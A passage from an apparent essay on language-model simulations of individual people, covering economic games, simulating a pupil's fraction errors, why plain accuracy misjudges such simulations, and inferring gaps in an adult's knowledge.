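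Neither explanation accounts well for the economic games, where no answer is correct and the simulations had no secret facts to forget. The most likely cause here is that **people's accounts of themselves are weak evidence of what they will do with money at stake**. An interview may reveal that Dr Matos values generosity, but not how much she would give a stranger if nobody were watching. Park and colleagues also suggest this cause, and they propose asking people to divide imaginary sums between themselves and others, which is closer to the behaviour in question. The success of fitted parameters supports this explanation too, since the best evidence about someone's choices in a game seems to be their earlier choices in a similar game.

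### Simulating what someone does not know

Simulating students is an obvious use for a model that can make a particular person's mistakes. Binz and colleagues hope such models could help design lessons. If a pupil adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5, a good simulation of this pupil should give 2/6 for 1/4 + 1/2. After a teacher explains the mistake, the simulation should also stop making it about as quickly as the pupil would, so it needs something like the pupil's learning rate.

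Ordinary accuracy is a poor way to judge such a simulation. Suppose the pupil gets 5 out of 20 questions wrong. If answers are marked only as right or wrong, a simulation that answers everything correctly matches the pupil on 15 questions, or 75%. A simulation that makes mistakes as often as the pupil, but on random questions, matches on only 62.5% on average. The first simulation scores higher even though it predicts none of the pupil's errors. A better test would count how many of the pupil's five wrong answers the simulation predicted exactly. The random simulation would get about one of those five questions wrong, and it would rarely give the same wrong answer as the pupil.

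One possible design would keep the pupil's knowledge separate from the language model's. A small explicit model would estimate which rules the pupil follows, and the language model would only put the resulting answer into words. Namazova and colleagues similarly suggest adding constraints from models of mental processes. The language model might still correct the pupil's mistake while writing, so researchers would have to check that the mistake is still in the output.

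It is harder to find out what an adult doesn't know than what a pupil doesn't know. Marked homework shows a pupil's mistakes, but people seldom write about facts they have never heard of. If twenty years of Dr Matos's letters never mention a certain drug interaction, she may be unaware of it, or she may never have had a patient who took both drugs. A few of her prescriptions or a short test could settle the question, but more of her writing would help little.
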